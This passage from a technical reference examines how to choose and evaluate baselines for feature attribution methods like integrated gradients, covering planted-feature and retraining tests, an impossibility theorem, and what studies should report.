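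An insertion test that starts from a blurred image would favour a blurred baseline, so a good score on that test doesn't show that blurring is the best way to represent absence. Kim and colleagues say that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels distortions caused by altering the image. This works for a distortion that raises or lowers both scores equally. But a baseline that matches the inserted values tends to raise the insertion score and lower the deletion score, and the subtraction adds these advantages together.

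The best baseline can also depend on the kind of image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, compared three choices by how well the attributions separate the regions that people had marked from the rest of the image. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for ordinary integrated gradients, with an edge detector for comparison:

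| Images | Black | Average of black and white | Average of two random images | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Open Images | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Retinas | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.643 |

Random baselines did best on everyday photographs and worst on the 165 photographs of retinas, which usually show a bright disc on a black background. A random baseline can scatter attributions over that background, while a black baseline gives it none, which may explain part of the difference.

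The edge detector compares each pixel with its neighbours and doesn't use the network at all. Yet on Open Images it scored higher than integrated gradients did with any of the three baselines. So a good score on this measure is weak evidence that a baseline shows what the network uses.

Kapishnikov and colleagues say their method performs well whatever the baseline. In its basic form, it scored only 0.619 on the retina images with a black baseline and 0.510, about the level of chance, with random ones. A version that forces the path back to the straight line at 20 points did much better, but its score still fell from 0.863 with a black baseline to 0.792 with random ones.

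### Planting the answer

One way around the missing record is to give the network an obvious feature to use. Sturmfels and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. On a scale from 0 to 255, the brightness is $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so the corner is black for a 0, dark grey for a 3 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was right more than 99% of the time. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

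Expected gradients with the training data as baselines highlighted the corner, while an edge detector followed by some smoothing traced the digit. Judging by eye, most people would find the edge detector's map more convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the network.

A single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour, so a black image gives none to the black corner of a 0, and a white image gives none to the white corner of a 9. If all digits are equally common, the average brightness of the corner is 127.5. The corners of a 4 and a 5 are close to that average, at 113 and 142, so in a linear model expected gradients would give them little attribution.

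For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a test by Bastings and colleagues. The tester plants words that reveal the answer, checks that the trained model uses them, and then sees whether the attributions rank them near the top. The check matters because a model may not use the planted words, in which case a good explanation should not rank them highly.

Newer benchmarks also plant patterns, but they mostly compare attribution methods rather than baselines. WOMBAT, the benchmark for molecular graphs, uses a baseline of zeros throughout. The simulated genetic data for Parkinson's disease were used to test different paths. Tan's experiments on small synthetic datasets are more informative here because they varied the baseline, and baselines near maximum entropy performed better.

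A planted feature can also make a baseline look better than it is. Suppose the baseline is the same digit with its corner painted black. Only the corner differs between the two images, so it gets all the attribution, however little the network depends on it. The baseline scores perfectly at finding the feature because whoever chose it already knew where the feature was.

Kapishnikov and colleagues devised a test that needs no planted feature. They start at a photograph, move to two random points in turn, and return to the photograph, using the start of each leg as its baseline. Because the loop ends where it began, they argue that each pixel's attributions should sum to zero over the loop. Integrated gradients doesn't guarantee this. For $x_1x_2$, the loop from (0, 0) through (1, 0) and (1, 1) back to (0, 0) gives totals of −1/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$. Over 10,000 loops on three networks,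 the squared error of integrated gradients was about four to five times that of their own method. But a method that assigns every change in output to the top left pixel passes the test perfectly, so passing it is only weak evidence that an attribution is right.

### Retraining the network

Removing pixels makes an image unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall even if those pixels were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network, and measure its accuracy. The new network can learn that the values inserted in their place carry no information. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it requires training another network for each fraction of pixels removed.

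The test shows which baseline finds features that are hard to replace. The result concerns the data more than the original network, as in the particle physics study, which retrained on only the top features. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a network that uses only the first of two highly correlated features. A correct explanation gives that feature all the credit. When researchers remove it and retrain, the new network uses the second feature and is about as accurate as before, so the correct explanation fails the test.

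The gaps can also carry information. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise that outline. Kim and colleagues accepted that this kind of leak affects ordinary insertion and deletion tests, and added a test designed to reduce it. They ran it with their usual baselines, so it doesn't show whether blurred baselines would keep their advantage over black ones.

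### Randomising the weights

The weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, and a second version that trains a network on shuffled labels, can show how much of a map comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which doesn't depend on the weights and caused the problem with the black baseline for handwritten digits. But the tests can't show which baseline is suitable. In a linear model with random coefficients centred on zero, the signed attributions have no correlation on average with those of the trained model, whatever the baseline, so every baseline passes. With absolute values, the correlation disappears if the baseline differs from every pixel by the same amount, such as 0.5 in a random direction, but there is no particular reason to think such an image represents absence.

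A failed test isn't conclusive either. Sturmfels and colleagues made another set of digit images, each with noise scattered over it at random, and the brightness of the noise encoded the digit. Expected gradients gave similar maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for one with random weights. The trained network used pixels scattered across the image, so its map should look like noise.

### An impossibility result

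The tests so far are meant to find a better baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, no baseline far from the input is adequate. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and Shapley methods have both properties.

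The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within a certain distance of its current value, for example whether a slightly higher credit score would help an applicant. It assumes that some of the baseline values lie outside that distance, as black nearly always does for a coloured pixel. It also assumes that the networks under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a different piecewise linear shape elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

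The main step of the proof is short. For a sum of separate functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the two properties together fix the attribution of feature $j$:

$$A_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X'_j)\big]$$

where $X'_j$ is the feature's value at a random baseline. The second term depends only on what the function does at the baseline values. Bending the function there can make $A_j$ any number at all, without changing anything near the input. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every local behaviour.

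Three networks with one input, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 illustrate this:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Peaks and falls | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The attribution is 1 in every row, but raising the input from 2 to 3 leaves the output unchanged in one row, raises it in another and lowers it in the third. Someone who reads a positive attribution as advice to increase the feature would be right in only one of the three rows.

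Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test for telling two local behaviours apart. If the test uses only the attributions, its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, which is the total you would get by tossing a coin. The gradient at the input does better, because it always detects whether the output responds to a small enough change. For example, the flat network at the start of this reference has a gradient of 0, which correctly describes the effect of a small change even though it misses the rise from the baseline.

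A worst case can be contrived, so they also calculated an average over simple models of the form $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the $n$-th powers of the baselines average between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign, meaning the opposite sign to the slope, for 25% to 50% of the models. With $n = 2$ and two equally likely baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the squares average 0.64 and the sign is wrong for 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the squares still average 0.64, but the sign is wrong for only 2%. Their condition therefore does not guarantee that range, and the choice of baseline still matters a lot on average.

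Their experiments used eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley methods, performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

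Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can be linear, complete and faithful at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved something narrower. Their theorem doesn't make the attributions in the table wrong as explanations of the difference between 0 and 2. Sarpong and Commey's general view that such failures arise when people use a method for a question it wasn't designed for is a better response to the theorem.

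That answer is reassuring only if people keep the questions separate, and they often don't. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

The theorem also allows baselines chosen to fit the question. If the baseline is the same loan applicant with a diploma added, completeness gives the diploma's exact effect on the model's output. But subtracting the outputs of two model runs gives the same number, as it does when masking one word at a time. Integrated gradients adds information only when several features differ and someone wants to divide the credit among them.

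### What to report about a baseline

No test so far can certify a baseline, so readers need to know which one a study used. Sarpong and Commey don't regard a change of baseline that changes the attributions as a failure in itself. They call it one only if researchers don't state their baseline, or present the attributions as the single correct ones. Their checklist has ten items, of which these bear most directly on baselines:

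| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| R3 | The baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples from it |
| R4 | How the method represents an absent feature, or which perturbations it uses |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies with the chosen baseline |
| R10 | Which known problems are likely in this setting, including sensitivity to the baseline |

Other items matter indirectly. Item R1 covers whether the explained output is a logit or a probability, R5 covers the path and the number of steps, and R7 covers the random seeds and the uncertainty when baselines come from a sample. R9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Relying on one measure would be risky because a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another, according to work by Tomsett and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey cite.

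Their survey also says that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more appropriate. It cites *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which supports the warning about black pixels but reaches no conclusion about which baseline is best.

Item R3 doesn't include the output at the baseline, which readers need to work out what the attributions add up to. It also helps to give the baseline in physical terms as well as in the network's encoding, and to name the value inserted in any ablation test. For an image classifier, a full statement could be as short as "Softmax probability of the predicted class; black image before colour normalisation; average output at the baseline 0.002; 200 steps on a straight line; ablation with the mean colour."
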